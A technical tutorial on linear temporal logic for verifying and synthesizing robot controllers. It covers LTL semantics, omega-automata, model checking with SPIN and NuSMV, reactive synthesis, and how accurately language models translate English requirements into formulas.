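# Linear temporal logic tools for verifying and synthesizing robot controllers

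## LTL and the questions the tools answer

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements about the order and recurrence of events. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, and hardware designers and later roboticists adopted it. An LTL formula combines Boolean logic with a few operators for time, so it can state a requirement such as "visit both loading bays again and again, and keep out of the crossing while a person is in it" in a form that software can process. Software can then check a model of the robot against the formula, search for a controller that satisfies it, or compute how likely the robot is to satisfy it. These results apply only to the model, so an engineer has to establish by other means whether the real robot behaves like the model.

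### Syntax and semantics

The smallest unit of a formula is an atomic proposition, a yes-or-no fact about the current step, such as "the robot is in the lab". Propositions can also describe the robot's surroundings. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the examples that a cup is on a table, which a person may change by taking the cup away, and that the robot and a human are a safe distance apart, which either of them can change.

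If p is an atomic proposition and φ and ψ are formulas, then p, ¬φ (not), φ ∧ ψ (and), X φ (next) and φ U ψ (until) are formulas. The operators ∨ (or) and → (implies) can be defined using ¬ and ∧.

A formula is true or false of an infinite sequence σ = σ₀σ₁σ₂…, in which σᵢ is the set of propositions that are true at step i. The rules, which Esparza, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Verification*, state in an equivalent form, are these:

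- p holds at step i if p belongs to σᵢ.
- ¬φ holds at step i if φ does not.
- φ ∧ ψ holds at step i if both φ and ψ do.
- X φ holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i up to, but not including, j.

The sequence satisfies the formula if the formula holds at step 0. Two abbreviations are especially common in practice: F φ ("eventually") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always") stands for ¬F¬φ. "Eventually" includes the present step, and φ U ψ is true only if ψ holds at the present step or a later one.

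The order in which G and F are nested changes a formula's meaning. GF φ means that φ holds infinitely often, which suits a patrol. FG φ means that φ holds at every step from some point on, which suits a robot that has to reach a place and stay there.

Steps have no fixed duration. The modeller may start a new step whenever some proposition changes, whenever the robot enters a new cell, or every tenth of a second. Tumova and colleagues list all these conventions. The choice changes the meaning of the operator X ("next"), which may refer to the next room or the next clock reading. A formula without X keeps its truth value if some steps repeat a finite number of times.

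LTL describes runs that never end, but real robots eventually stop. Vardi's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* treats a program that terminates as repeating its last state forever. A variant called LTLf applies the same operators to finite sequences.

### A robot at a crossing

Consider three cells in a line: a, then c, then b. Cell c is a crossing that people also use. At each step the environment first decides whether a person is in the crossing, which makes the proposition h true or false. The robot then stays where it is or moves one cell. The propositions a, b and c record where it stands after the move. The robot waits in a before the first step. The requirement is

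GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G(h → ¬c).

In words, the robot must visit a and b infinitely often each, and never be in c while a person is there. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger example of the same kind, in which a robot in an office building must visit two offices infinitely often, avoid the conference room while it is busy, and reach the break room at least once.

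Here is a run that satisfies the requirement. After step 5 it starts again from step 0, and so on without end.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h (person in crossing) | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Robot's cell after its move | c | b | b | c | a | a |

The robot crosses only at steps 0 and 3, when the crossing is free, and each round takes it to both ends.

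A run that violates the requirement begins the same way. At step 0 there is no person and the robot moves to c. At step 1 a person arrives and the robot stays in c. The sequence starts {c}, {h, c}, and the run violates the requirement whatever happens from step 2 onward.

### Safety and liveness

That violation happened at a definite moment. G(h → ¬c) is a safety requirement, which Esparza and colleagues define as a requirement for which every violating run has a "bad prefix", a finite opening that no continuation can turn into a satisfying run.

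GF b, by contrast, is a liveness requirement, which means that every finite opening of a run has some continuation that satisfies it, and only the whole infinite run can violate it. Suppose a person stands in the crossing at every step and the robot waits in a forever. The robot never breaks the rule about the crossing, but the run violates GF b because the robot never reaches b. No single step is the moment of failure, because even after a thousand steps the person could still leave and the robot could still cross. Many formulas mix the two types. A run can violate φ U ψ at a definite step, if φ fails before ψ holds, or only over the whole infinite run, if φ holds forever and ψ never does.

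A test drive can refute a safety requirement but cannot establish it for all future runs. It can neither refute nor establish the liveness requirement GF b. Software can check liveness on a finite model because an infinite run must return to a state it has already visited. So if any run violates an LTL formula, some violating run is a lasso, which is a finite path followed by a cycle that repeats forever. For the waiting robot, the cycle is a single state.

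### Models, automata and policies

The usual finite model is a transition system, which consists of states, actions, the allowed moves between states, the possible initial states, and a labelling that lists the propositions true in each state. In the crossing example, a state is a value of h together with a cell, so there are six states. Each legal move of the robot can be paired with either next value of h, which gives 28 moves between states. A run is an infinite path through the system, and its labels form the sequence σ.

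The tools rarely work on a formula directly. They first translate it into an omega-automaton, a finite machine that reads σ one step at a time and changes its own state as it goes. Since σ has no end, there is no final state to inspect, and acceptance depends on which states recur:

- A Büchi automaton accepts σ if it has a run over σ that visits some accepting state infinitely often. Vardi compares this to a green light that must come on infinitely many times.
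- A Rabin automaton carries a list of pairs of state sets. It accepts if, for some pair, the run visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often.
- A parity automaton carries a number on each state and accepts if the highest number that recurs forever is even (some authors use the lowest, or odd numbers).

Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, but it may be nondeterministic, with several possible next states for the same input. Some formulas, such as FG p, have no equivalent deterministic Büchi automaton. Rabin and parity automata matter because every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic automaton of each type.

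The automaton for the crossing requirement needs only three states. In the first, the robot must next reach a, and in the second, it must next reach b. The automaton enters the third, accepting state when the robot reaches b, completing a round, and then returns to one of the first two. No state has a transition for a step in which both h and c are true. The product of a transition system and an automaton is a combined model in which each state pairs a state of one with a state of the other. Here it has at most 6 × 3 = 18 states. A path through the product represents a run of the robot and records how far the requirement has progressed.

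When the environment behaves randomly, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP). In each state the agent chooses an action, and the next state is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Fixing the policy removes the agent's choices and leaves a purely probabilistic model called the induced Markov chain.

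A policy may need memory. If a robot in c must continue to the far end, its next move depends on which end it came from. The automaton state records this but the cell alone does not, so software that computes policies for LTL works on the product.

### Four questions

**Can any run satisfy the formula?** A satisfiability check takes only the formula as input and returns either a sequence that satisfies it or the answer that none exists. According to Vardi, an unsatisfiable formula most likely indicates a mistake in the specification. A valid formula is also useless as a requirement, because every sequence satisfies it.

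The satisfiability check is quick and worth running, but it doesn't take the floor plan into account. If the crossing requirement also includes G h, meaning that a person is always in the way, the formula is still satisfiable. A sequence in which the robot jumps straight from a to b and back satisfies it, although the robot can't make that jump in the corridor.

**Does this model satisfy the formula?** Model checking takes a transition system and a formula. It returns "yes" if every run of the system satisfies the formula, and otherwise returns a run that violates it as a counterexample. The standard method builds an automaton for the negation of the formula, forms its product with the system, and searches the product for a lasso, which is a path leading into a cycle, with an accepting state on the cycle. If there is none, no run violates the formula.

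The corridor model without a controller fails the specification because it allows the robot to stay in *a* forever. A fairer test adds a controller that makes the robot wait at each end until *h* is false, enter *c*, and leave for the far end at the next step. This controller never violates the safety part of the specification, but the model checker still returns a counterexample in which the person never leaves.

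A robot that doesn't have to react to its environment needs only one run that satisfies the formula. According to Tumova and colleagues, planners find one by taking the product of the robot's model and an automaton for the formula, without negating it. Any accepting lasso in the product is a plan.

**Does a controller exist?** Alonzo Church posed this problem for circuits long before LTL, along with the problem that became model checking. According to Vardi (2008), researchers largely left the checking problem alone until the early 1980s but continued to work on synthesis. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes the modern version as a game. The input is a formula whose propositions are divided between those the environment controls and those the system controls. At each step both sides choose values for their own propositions, usually with the environment going first,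 and the system wins if the resulting infinite sequence satisfies the formula. Reactive synthesis either produces a controller that wins whatever the environment does or reports that the specification is unrealizable. Some programs also return the environment's winning strategy, which helps explain why a specification is unrealizable.

The crossing requirement is unrealizable under the corridor's movement rules. If the environment keeps h true forever, the robot cannot visit both ends without entering c at a forbidden moment. If the specification assumes that the crossing is free infinitely often, the waiting controller satisfies it.

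The order of moves also matters. If the robot had to move before learning h, the environment could make h true exactly when the robot was in c. The crossing would then be free infinitely often, but no controller could use it.

**With what probability does the formula hold?** The input is a formula and either a Markov chain or an MDP. For a Markov chain, the output is the probability that the formula holds. For an MDP, it is the highest or lowest probability that any policy can achieve, usually with a policy that achieves it.

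Suppose a person is in the crossing with probability 0.3 at each step, independently of the past. Under the waiting controller, the chance that the robot finds the crossing occupied ten times in a row is 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million, and the chance that it finds it occupied forever is zero. The requirement therefore holds with probability 1. This is a weaker guarantee than holding on every run, because the run that violated the requirement in model checking still exists, although it has probability zero. The guarantee also depends on 0.3 being accurate for real people, or at least on their leaving the crossing often enough.

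### Worst-case cost and practice

Satisfiability and model checking are both PSPACE-complete, meaning that an algorithm can solve them with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and that they are as hard as any problem with that property. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2016) credits Lichtenstein and Pnueli (1985) with a model-checking algorithm that takes time exponential in the formula but linear in the model. RWTH Aachen's *Complexity and correctness* states the bound as O(|TS| · 2^|φ|), where |TS| is the size of the transition system and |φ| is the length of the formula.

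Esparza and colleagues conclude that the bound's linear factor, the size of the model, causes more trouble than the factor exponential in the formula, because formulas are short and their automata rarely reach the exponential size. Engineers describe models compactly, and a short description can stand for a very large number of states. Twenty robots, each in its own three-cell corridor, have 3²⁰ joint positions, about 3.5 billion, although the description fits on a page. The bound is linear in the number of positions. Measured against the size of the description, the problem is harder, and *Complexity Results for Model Checking* proves that it is PSPACE-complete for systems such as bounded Petri nets (diagrams of concurrent processes in which tokens move between places).

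Even so, tools answer most of the LTL questions in their developers' own competition. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most productive tool gave 58,135 LTL answers on 1,953 Petri-net instances. Each instance had 32 formulas, so the tool answered about 93% of the total, within 16 gigabytes of memory and at most an hour per run.

Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that LTL synthesis is 2-EXPTIME-complete. The worst-case time is doubly exponential, on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) for an input of length n. That is about 4.3 billion for n = 5 and a 309-digit number for n = 10. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) calls this complexity a major obstacle to practical use.

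Benchmark problems vary more in difficulty than the bound suggests. Of the 1,585 problems in the 2025 edition of SYNTCOMP, the annual competition for synthesis tools, Křetínský and colleagues found that every program they compared solved 924 in under ten seconds, while none solved 128 within half an hour. *Acacia-Bonsai* (2022) had reported a similar split for 2021, when at least one tool solved 864 of 945 formulas in under 20 seconds and no tool solved 50 of them. One reason is that the automaton can be doubly exponential in size while a winning strategy uses only a small part of it, so a program that explores the right part first never builds the rest.

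Another way around the bound is to guess a controller and check it, which turns synthesis into model checking when a small enough controller exists. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) tests this approach on 1,586 SYNTCOMP problems. A general-purpose language model proposed circuits, a model checker tested them, and the language model got up to two chances to repair its proposal using a counterexample. This method solved 1,467 problems, compared with 1,297 for the winner of the 2025 competition. The two ran on different hardware and with different budgets, so the comparison provides little evidence about efficiency. However, many problems that the winner did not solve had solutions that were easy enough to check.

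The complexity of computing probabilities depends on whether the model contains choices. *Linear-Time Model Checking Branching Processes* (2021) notes that checking a Markov chain, which has none, against LTL is PSPACE-hard, and its main theorem implies that deciding whether the probability is exactly 1 needs at most polynomial memory. An MDP does have choices, and checking one generally requires a deterministic automaton, whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The automaton for the crossing requirement has only three states.

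The complexity classes thus rule out a program that is fast on every input, but they are almost useless for predicting how long a particular input will take. Running the tool on a small version of the model, then enlarging the model step by step, gives a better estimate. All the bounds assume a finite model. For robots with continuous dynamics, some of these questions have no general algorithm.

| Question | Input | Output | Kind of tool |
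|---|---|---|---|
| Can any run satisfy the formula? | Formula | Example sequence, or "unsatisfiable" | Satisfiability checker |
| Does this model satisfy it? | Transition system and formula | "Yes", or a counterexample | Model checker |
| Does a controller exist? | Formula, with its propositions divided between environment and system | Controller, or "unrealizable" | Reactive synthesis tool |
| With what probability does it hold? | Markov chain or MDP, and formula | Probability, and for an MDP usually a policy | Probabilistic model checker |

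## Writing a requirement and turning it into an automaton

A model checker or synthesis tool works from the formula alone, so if the formula doesn't mean what the engineer intended, the tool verifies the wrong property, or builds a controller for it, without warning. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students and researchers on LTL and found that translating English into formulas was the most common source of errors. They began the project after two of them attended a roboticist's talk whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

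### Propositions, patterns and structured English

The engineer first decides which facts become atomic propositions. Each proposition should describe one positive fact about the current step. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed formulas produced by language models and found that they often combined several conditions in one proposition. Some models also defined "connection unsuccessful" separately instead of negating "connection successful", which allows both to be true at once. Verbs of change can also lead to unnecessary propositions. "The robot enters the crossing" can be written as ¬c ∧ X c, where c means "the robot is in the crossing".

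For the formula itself, many engineers start from a template. Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a collection of specification patterns in 1998, and Spot's *genltl*, a formula generator, includes 55 formulas from it. Each pattern combines a core requirement with a scope, the part of the run to which it applies. "Never enter c" is G ¬c over the whole run. From an alarm until the all-clear, it becomes

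G((alarm ∧ ¬clear) → (¬c W clear)).

The operator W, "weak until", works like U but is also true if its left side holds forever. If the formula used U instead, it would also require the all-clear to come eventually.

Most robot missions combine a few shapes:

| Mission | Formula |
|---|---|
| Visit a and b in any order | F a ∧ F b |
| Visit a, and b at some point after it | F(a ∧ F b) |
| Visit b, but not before a | (¬b U a) ∧ F b |
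| Patrol a and b | GF a ∧ GF b |
| Reach b and stay there | FG b |
| Go to b after every call | G(call → F b) |
| Keep out of c while a person is there | G(h → ¬c) |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse. A robot that visits b, then a, then b again satisfies the second formula and violates the third.

Structured-English tools let people write requirements without logical symbols. FRET, a NASA tool, accepts sentences in a restricted language called FRETish, which has slots for items such as the condition, component, timing and response. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, it translates them into metric temporal logic, which adds time bounds to the operators, and other programs then check whether the requirements are realizable or whether a model satisfies them. The fixed grammar gives each sentence one meaning, but users must learn it, and most requirements in industry are written in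 ordinary prose.

### Translation by language models

Language models can translate requirements written in ordinary prose into formulas. An early system, nl2spec (2023), prompted the model to pair each phrase of the requirement with a piece of the formula, so that a user could correct one piece without rewriting the rest.

The measured accuracy of translating natural language into LTL varies greatly with the test. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) introduced a benchmark with 43 formula templates. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) state that reported accuracy on this benchmark is around 95% to 100% when placeholders replace domain-specific phrases. The five newer models they ran on the same requirements reached only 62% to 76%.

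Their own benchmark has 1,475 formulas, most of them far more varied than the templates. Software generated the formulas at random and described them in English by fixed rules, and language models then paraphrased the descriptions. A translation of the English counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, translating 68% correctly, or 69% when the prompt included examples. Accuracy fell as the formula's Büchi automaton grew, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less. On instructions for a robot moving among coloured regions, the same model scored 48%.

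Problems in the English paraphrases caused some of those failures. After reviewing the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly, Bayat and colleagues rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, and average accuracy rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. Random formulas are also more unusual than most real requirements. Newcomb and Ochoa used 15 requirements from real software documents and judged 450 formulas by hand. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. With five attempts, each model produced a correct formula for 87% to 93% of the requirements, but someone who reads LTL still had to identify it.

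Matching phrases to an existing list of propositions is even harder. On requirements that need this matching, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports 28% accuracy for a purpose-built system and at most 15% for GPT-4o, which often used the wrong proposition names or invented new ones. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in all these studies, so current accuracy is probably higher.

A person therefore has to review the formula. Bayat and colleagues translate it back into English with fixed rules and ask the user to confirm the translation. This translation is a better check than the language model's own explanation, which may describe the requirement in the prompt instead of the formula the model wrote.

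### Mining formulas from traces

Given logs of good and bad runs, software can search for a formula that separates them. Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, describe the usual goal as finding the smallest LTLf formula that every good run satisfies and every bad run violates. The problem is NP-complete, and they report that Scarlet, the leading earlier tool, could not reliably find formulas with more than 15 operators and propositions. Their tool, Bolt, enumerates formulas up to about size eight and then combines them with "and" and "or". It was over 100 times faster on more than 70% of the benchmarks.

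Most specification miners also assume that the logs are correct. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for faulty sensors by letting the search correct a limited number of wrong values in each trace.

A mined formula describes the examples, which may not reflect what anyone intended. Finite logs are especially poor evidence of recurrence. Over a finite trace, GF a means only that a holds at the last step. If a and b represent being at two different locations, GF a ∧ GF b would require the robot to finish at both at once. A miner given patrol logs must therefore return another formula, such as F a ∧ F b.

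### Two errors that traces reveal

Evaluating a formula on a few short traces catches mistakes that are hard to see by reading the formula. For example, we can add a proposition "call" to the corridor that runs from a through the crossing c to b, and make it true when somebody at b presses a button.

| Trace | G(call → F b) | F a ∧ F b | GF a ∧ GF b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stays in a forever, no call | true | false | false |
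| Robot stays in a forever, call at step 0 | false | false | false |
| Robot goes a, c, b, then stays in b, no call | true | true | false |
| Robot repeats a, c, b, c forever, no call | true | true | true |

In the first row, a robot that never moves satisfies the requirement about calls, because an implication is true whenever its trigger is false. If the modeller forgets to connect the button, the trigger is false in every run, so a model checker reports that the requirement holds.

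Newcomb and Ochoa found a subtler version of the error. One requirement permitted a manual override except under two named conditions. GPT-5 mini wrote an implication whose trigger was the absence of both conditions. When either condition held, the trigger was false, so the formula allowed the override in exactly the cases the requirement excluded. The correct implication runs in the other direction, from either condition to "no override". Across the six models, only 17% of first attempts at this requirement were correct.

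The third row shows the effect of writing F where the engineer meant GF. The robot visits both ends once and stops, which satisfies F a ∧ F b but is not a patrol.

### Checks to run before building a model

**Satisfiability.** The satisfiability check becomes stronger if the formula also states basic facts about the building. In the corridor, the robot is always in exactly one cell and cannot jump between the ends:

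G(exactly one of a, b, c) ∧ G(a → X ¬b) ∧ G(b → X ¬a).

With these facts added, the crossing requirement and G h (a person is always in the way) can no longer both be satisfied, because a robot that starts in a or b can never leave it.

**Vacuity.** Part of a specification is vacuous if removing it would not change which behaviors the specification allows. For a requirement such as G(call → F b), the first test is whether the specification is still satisfiable with F call added. If not, the trigger, call, can never occur. The second test is whether the rest of the specification already implies the requirement. In the crossing example it does, since a robot that satisfies GF b will always visit b after a call. The requirement does not enforce a prompt response to calls, even if the engineer intended one, because F b sets no deadline. The model can also make a trigger impossible, so the first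 test is worth repeating once the model exists.

**Equivalence.** Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if both φ ∧ ¬ψ and ¬φ ∧ ψ are unsatisfiable. Any sequence that satisfies either of these formulas is a case where φ and ψ differ. This check is useful for comparing several translations of one sentence. GPT-5.2 had the highest first-attempt accuracy in Newcomb and Ochoa's test but the lowest agreement between attempts, partly because it wrote the same requirement in different ways. Agreement is only weak evidence of correctness, since several models made the same mistake about the override.

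**Example traces.** Spot's *ltl2tgba* can print a sequence that satisfies a formula. This command asks for one that satisfies the version with F but violates the version with GF:

`ltl2tgba --stats='%w' 'F a & F b & !(G F a & G F b)'`

It is worth reading one example that satisfies the requirement and one that violates it. A single example covers little, but adding a condition such as `F call` restricts the examples to the case of interest.

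### Building an automaton for a patrol

Spot is a library for LTL and omega-automata with command-line, Python and C++ interfaces. EPITA, a French engineering school, develops it. The command `ltl2tgba` translates a formula into an automaton. Other commands compare formulas or build monitors, and `ltlsynt` synthesizes controllers.

The patrol GF a ∧ GF b is small enough to translate by hand. A Büchi automaton has one set of accepting states, so it has to combine two recurring events into one. It can do this by waiting for a, then for b, and then starting again:

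| Current state | a and b | only a | only b | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a | Done | Wait for b | Wait for a | Wait for a |
| Wait for b | Done | Wait for b | Done | Wait for b |
| Done (accepting) | Done | Wait for b | Wait for a | Wait for a |

The automaton starts in "Wait for a". If a and b both recur forever, every wait ends, and the run reaches "Done" infinitely often. If the robot stops in b for good, the automaton eventually stays in "Wait for a" and rejects the run. Removing every transition on which h and c are both true gives the three-state automaton for the crossing requirement.

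By default, Spot puts acceptance marks on transitions and allows several sets of marks. An accepting run must visit each set infinitely often. The patrol then needs only one state, whose transitions carry one mark when a is true and another when b is true. In *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas*, Cichoń, Czubak and Jasiński proved that a patrol of n places needs n + 1 states in an ordinary Büchi automaton, so even long patrols need few states.

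Owl, a library whose developers include Jan Křetínský and Salomon Sickert, labels each automaton state with formulas that describe what the rest of the run must satisfy. For F(a ∧ F b), the first state is labeled with the whole formula. After a step where a holds, the formula simplifies to F b, and after a later step where b holds, nothing remains to be satisfied. Formulas that require recurrence need extra bookkeeping. Křetínský and colleagues explain that a state's label contains everything needed to compute its successors, so a synthesis program can build the automaton piece by piece. TUM's *Rabinizer 4* offers related translations as commands, and `ltl2dgra --annotations` prints the labels.

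### Why some tasks need determinism

In a nondeterministic automaton, the correct transition can depend on input that comes later. This isn't a problem in model checking, which searches the product for any accepting lasso. The search chooses the automaton's transitions together with the system's, so it can base each choice on the whole run.

A policy in an MDP cannot foresee which of the automaton's guesses will be right. For example, the formula X h ∨ X ¬h, where h means that a person is in the crossing, holds on every sequence, but an automaton for it may guess at the first step whether h will hold at the second. If the probability of a person is 0.3, the best guess is "no person", which is right with probability 0.7. The product of the MDP and the automaton therefore gives a satisfaction probability of 0.7 instead of the correct 1. In synthesis, the environment could make every guess wrong.

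For MDPs, the standard remedy is a deterministic Rabin automaton. Sickert, Esparza and colleagues offer a smaller alternative in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*. The first part of a limit-deterministic automaton may be nondeterministic but contains no accepting transitions. The second part is deterministic, and a run that enters it never leaves. In general, such an automaton can only be used to determine whether the probability of satisfying a requirement is 0, 1 or in between. Their construction also gives the exact value, because a run can delay its jump to the second part without losing the chance to accept. Under a fixed policy, a run on a finite model almost surely enters a group of states that it never leaves. It is then settled which "always" requirements hold, so the policy can jump at that point.

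Delaying the jump does not help an automaton when the environment acts as an opponent. The formula FG ¬h ∨ GF h is true of every sequence, since people either eventually stop coming or keep coming forever. But an automaton may have to jump to a part that checks only one of these cases. If it jumps to "people have stopped coming", the environment can send one more person. If it jumps to "people keep coming", the environment can never send anyone again.

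Synthesis tools therefore commonly use deterministic parity automata. Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues (2022) build these from limit-deterministic Büchi automata in *From linear temporal logic and limit-deterministic Büchi automata to deterministic parity automata*. Translating LTL to a limit-deterministic automaton and then directly to a parity automaton would give a triple-exponential bound, but their construction uses the formulas on the limit-deterministic automaton's states to keep it doubly exponential.

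| Task | Suitable automaton |
|---|---|
| Model checking | Nondeterministic Büchi |
| Probabilities in an MDP | Deterministic Rabin, or a suitable limit-deterministic Büchi |
| Reactive synthesis | Deterministic parity |

Spot's `-D` option favors deterministic automata but doesn't guarantee them. For example, it returns a nondeterministic Büchi automaton for FG a because no deterministic one exists. Combining `-D` with `-G`, which allows other acceptance conditions, or `-P`, which selects parity acceptance, guarantees a deterministic result.

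### How large the automaton can get

Even for a simple formula, a deterministic automaton can be much larger than a nondeterministic one. For G p₁ ∨ … ∨ G pₙ, Spot builds a nondeterministic automaton with n + 1 states: an initial state and one for each proposition that could hold forever. The deterministic automaton has 2ⁿ − 1 states, because it must track which propositions have held at every step so far. For ten propositions, the two automata have 11 and 1,023 states.

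Sickert and colleagues prove that the growth can be doubly exponential. In their formula family, each round of the sequence lists some n-bit codes and ends with a code that must have been on the list. For example, a robot might read out the codes of several storage bays and then have to go to one of them. A nondeterministic automaton can guess the final code and check that it appears on the list. A deterministic automaton has to store the whole set of listed codes, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets, while the formula's length grows only with n².

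| n | Possible codes | States, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |

The bound covers limit-deterministic Büchi automata, of which deterministic ones are a special case, so no better translator can avoid it.

For other formulas, the number of states depends heavily on the translator. Sickert and colleagues compared 2016-era tools on conjunctions of k fairness conditions of the form GF aᵢ ∨ FG bᵢ. For k = 2, ltl2dstar, which first builds a Büchi automaton and then determinizes it, produced 4,385 states. Rabinizer, which translates the formula directly, produced 13, and the new limit-deterministic translation produced 5. For k = 3, ltl2dstar exceeded the limit of five minutes or 4 gigabytes of memory, while Rabinizer produced 198 states and the limit-deterministic translation produced 9.

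Common requirements usually produce small automata. In the 2022 comparison of parity translations, the intermediate automata for Dwyer's patterns had a median of four to six states, depending on the method, and the largest had 123. Removing even a few states still helps, because each extra automaton state can add another copy of the whole model to the product.

### Passing the automaton to another tool

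The Hanoi Omega-Automata (HOA) format is a text format that lets one program build an automaton and another use it. Here is the one-state automaton for the patrol:

```
HOA: v1
States: 1
Start: 0
AP: 2 "a" "b"
Acceptance: 2 Inf(0)&Inf(1)
--BODY--
State: 0
[!0&!1] 0
[0&!1]  0 {0}
[!0&1]  0 {1}
[0&1]   0 {0 1}
--END--
```

The AP line numbers the propositions, so 0 stands for a and 1 for b inside the square brackets. The next state follows each square bracket, and the curly brackets list the transition's acceptance marks. The Acceptance line requires both marks to occur infinitely often. Because this line can hold any Boolean combination of marks that must occur infinitely often (Inf) or only finitely often (Fin), the same format can describe Büchi, Rabin and parity automata.

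Spot and Owl read and write HOA. The probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm can call an external translator and read its HOA output. A program that reads the format may still reject a particular file, for example because the automaton is nondeterministic or has its acceptance marks on transitions instead of states. Spot's options `-D -G` produce a deterministic automaton, and `-S` puts the marks on states. The model checker Spin uses its own notation, the never claim, which `ltl2tgba -s` produces.

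## Checking a discrete model of a robot

A model checker searches the product of a model and an automaton built from the negated requirement. The model of the crossing robot is small enough that a reader can follow the whole procedure by hand.

### One check, step by step

Suppose the controller moves the robot one cell per step, from a to c, b, c, a and so on, whether or not anybody is in the crossing. The robot has four phases if we count the two directions through c separately: a, c toward b, b, and c toward a. Each phase can occur with either value of h, which makes eight states. People can enter or leave the crossing at any step, so each state has two successors, one with a person in the crossing and one without.

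The requirement is GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G(h → ¬c). The checker first negates it:

FG ¬a ∨ FG ¬b ∨ F(h ∧ c).

In words, the robot stops visiting a for good, or stops visiting b for good, or at some step shares the crossing with a person. The next step is to build a Büchi automaton for this formula. Four states are enough:

| Automaton state | Entered from "Start" on | Stays on | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
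| Start | (initial state) | any input | no |
| No more a | ¬a | ¬a | yes |
| No more b | ¬b | ¬b | yes |
| Violated | h ∧ c | any input | yes |

Moving from "Start" to "No more a" is a guess that the robot will never visit a again. If the robot returns to a, the automaton has no transition to take and the guess fails.

The product pairs the eight robot states with the four automaton states. Of the 32 pairs, 28 are reachable, because "No more a" never occurs with the robot in a, nor "No more b" with the robot in b. The checker then looks for a reachable cycle that contains an accepting state, and it finds one at once. If a person is in the crossing at step 0, the robot drives in anyway, the automaton moves to "Violated", and four steps later the same pair can recur. The checker returns this run, which repeats from step 0:

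| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h (person in crossing) | yes | no | no | no |
| Robot's cell after its move | c | b | c | a |

Only step 0 matters here. The other steps appear because a counterexample to an LTL formula is an infinite run. The robot reaches both ends in every round, so no cycle passes through "No more a" or "No more b". GF a and GF b would therefore hold if checked separately, and the fault is only in the safety part. Checking each part of a requirement separately often locates a fault faster than reading a long counterexample.

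One repair is to make the robot wait at either end while h is true. The model then has six reachable states and the product has 14, none of which is "Violated". The checker still finds the liveness failure described earlier, in which h stays true forever. If the robot is in a and the person stays, the model remains in the same state, which forms an accepting cycle of length one when paired with "No more b".

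Assuming that the crossing is free infinitely often removes this counterexample. A run that violates GF ¬h → (GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G(h → ¬c)) must have h false infinitely often, which rules out the one-state cycle. The checker confirms the formula.

Here is the first controller, the one that never waits, in the input language of NuSMV and nuXmv, two related model checkers:

```
MODULE main
VAR
  h   : boolean;
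  pos : {a, c_to_b, b, c_to_a};
DEFINE
  c := pos in {c_to_b, c_to_a};
ASSIGN
  init(pos) := c_to_b;
  next(pos) := case
    pos = a      : c_to_b;
    pos = c_to_b : b;
    pos = b      : c_to_a;
    TRUE         : a;
  esac;
LTLSPEC G F (pos = a) & G F (pos = b) & G (h -> !c)
```

The file never assigns h, so h may take either value at each step. The robot will wait if the initial value is changed to `h ? a : c_to_b` and the case list starts with `pos = a & next(h) : a;` and `pos = b & next(h) : b;`.

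### Explicit search in SPIN

SPIN, which Gerard Holzmann and colleagues began at Bell Labs in 1980, visits product states one at a time and stores each one. Its standard method for checking liveness is nested depth-first search. The first search explores the product. Whenever it finishes exploring the states reachable from an accepting state, it starts a second search from that state for a path back to it. SPIN records the visited states separately for each search, so neither search visits a state twice, and the total time is linear in the size of the product. SPIN builds the product during the search and can stop at the first violation.

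Partial-order reduction also shrinks the search. Suppose ten robots in separate rooms each make one move, and the formula mentions none of these moves. The moves can happen in 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 1,024 combined states. All the orders end in the same combined state, so the search can follow just one, through 11 states. This works only for formulas whose truth does not depend on repeated steps, which is why SPIN's formula translator has no X operator, according to Arch Linux's manual page *SPIN(1)*.

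SPIN models are written in Promela, a language for concurrent processes. Four commands generate a checker in C, compile it, run it and replay the counterexample:

```
spin -a crossing.pml
cc -o pan pan.c
./pan -a
spin -t -p crossing.pml
```

The `-a` in the third line turns on the search for accepting cycles. Without it, SPIN can fail to report a liveness violation. SPIN negates a formula written inside the model file, but a never claim produced separately, for example with Spot, has to describe the violation. If an engineer forgets to negate the formula before generating the claim, SPIN will report correct runs as errors.

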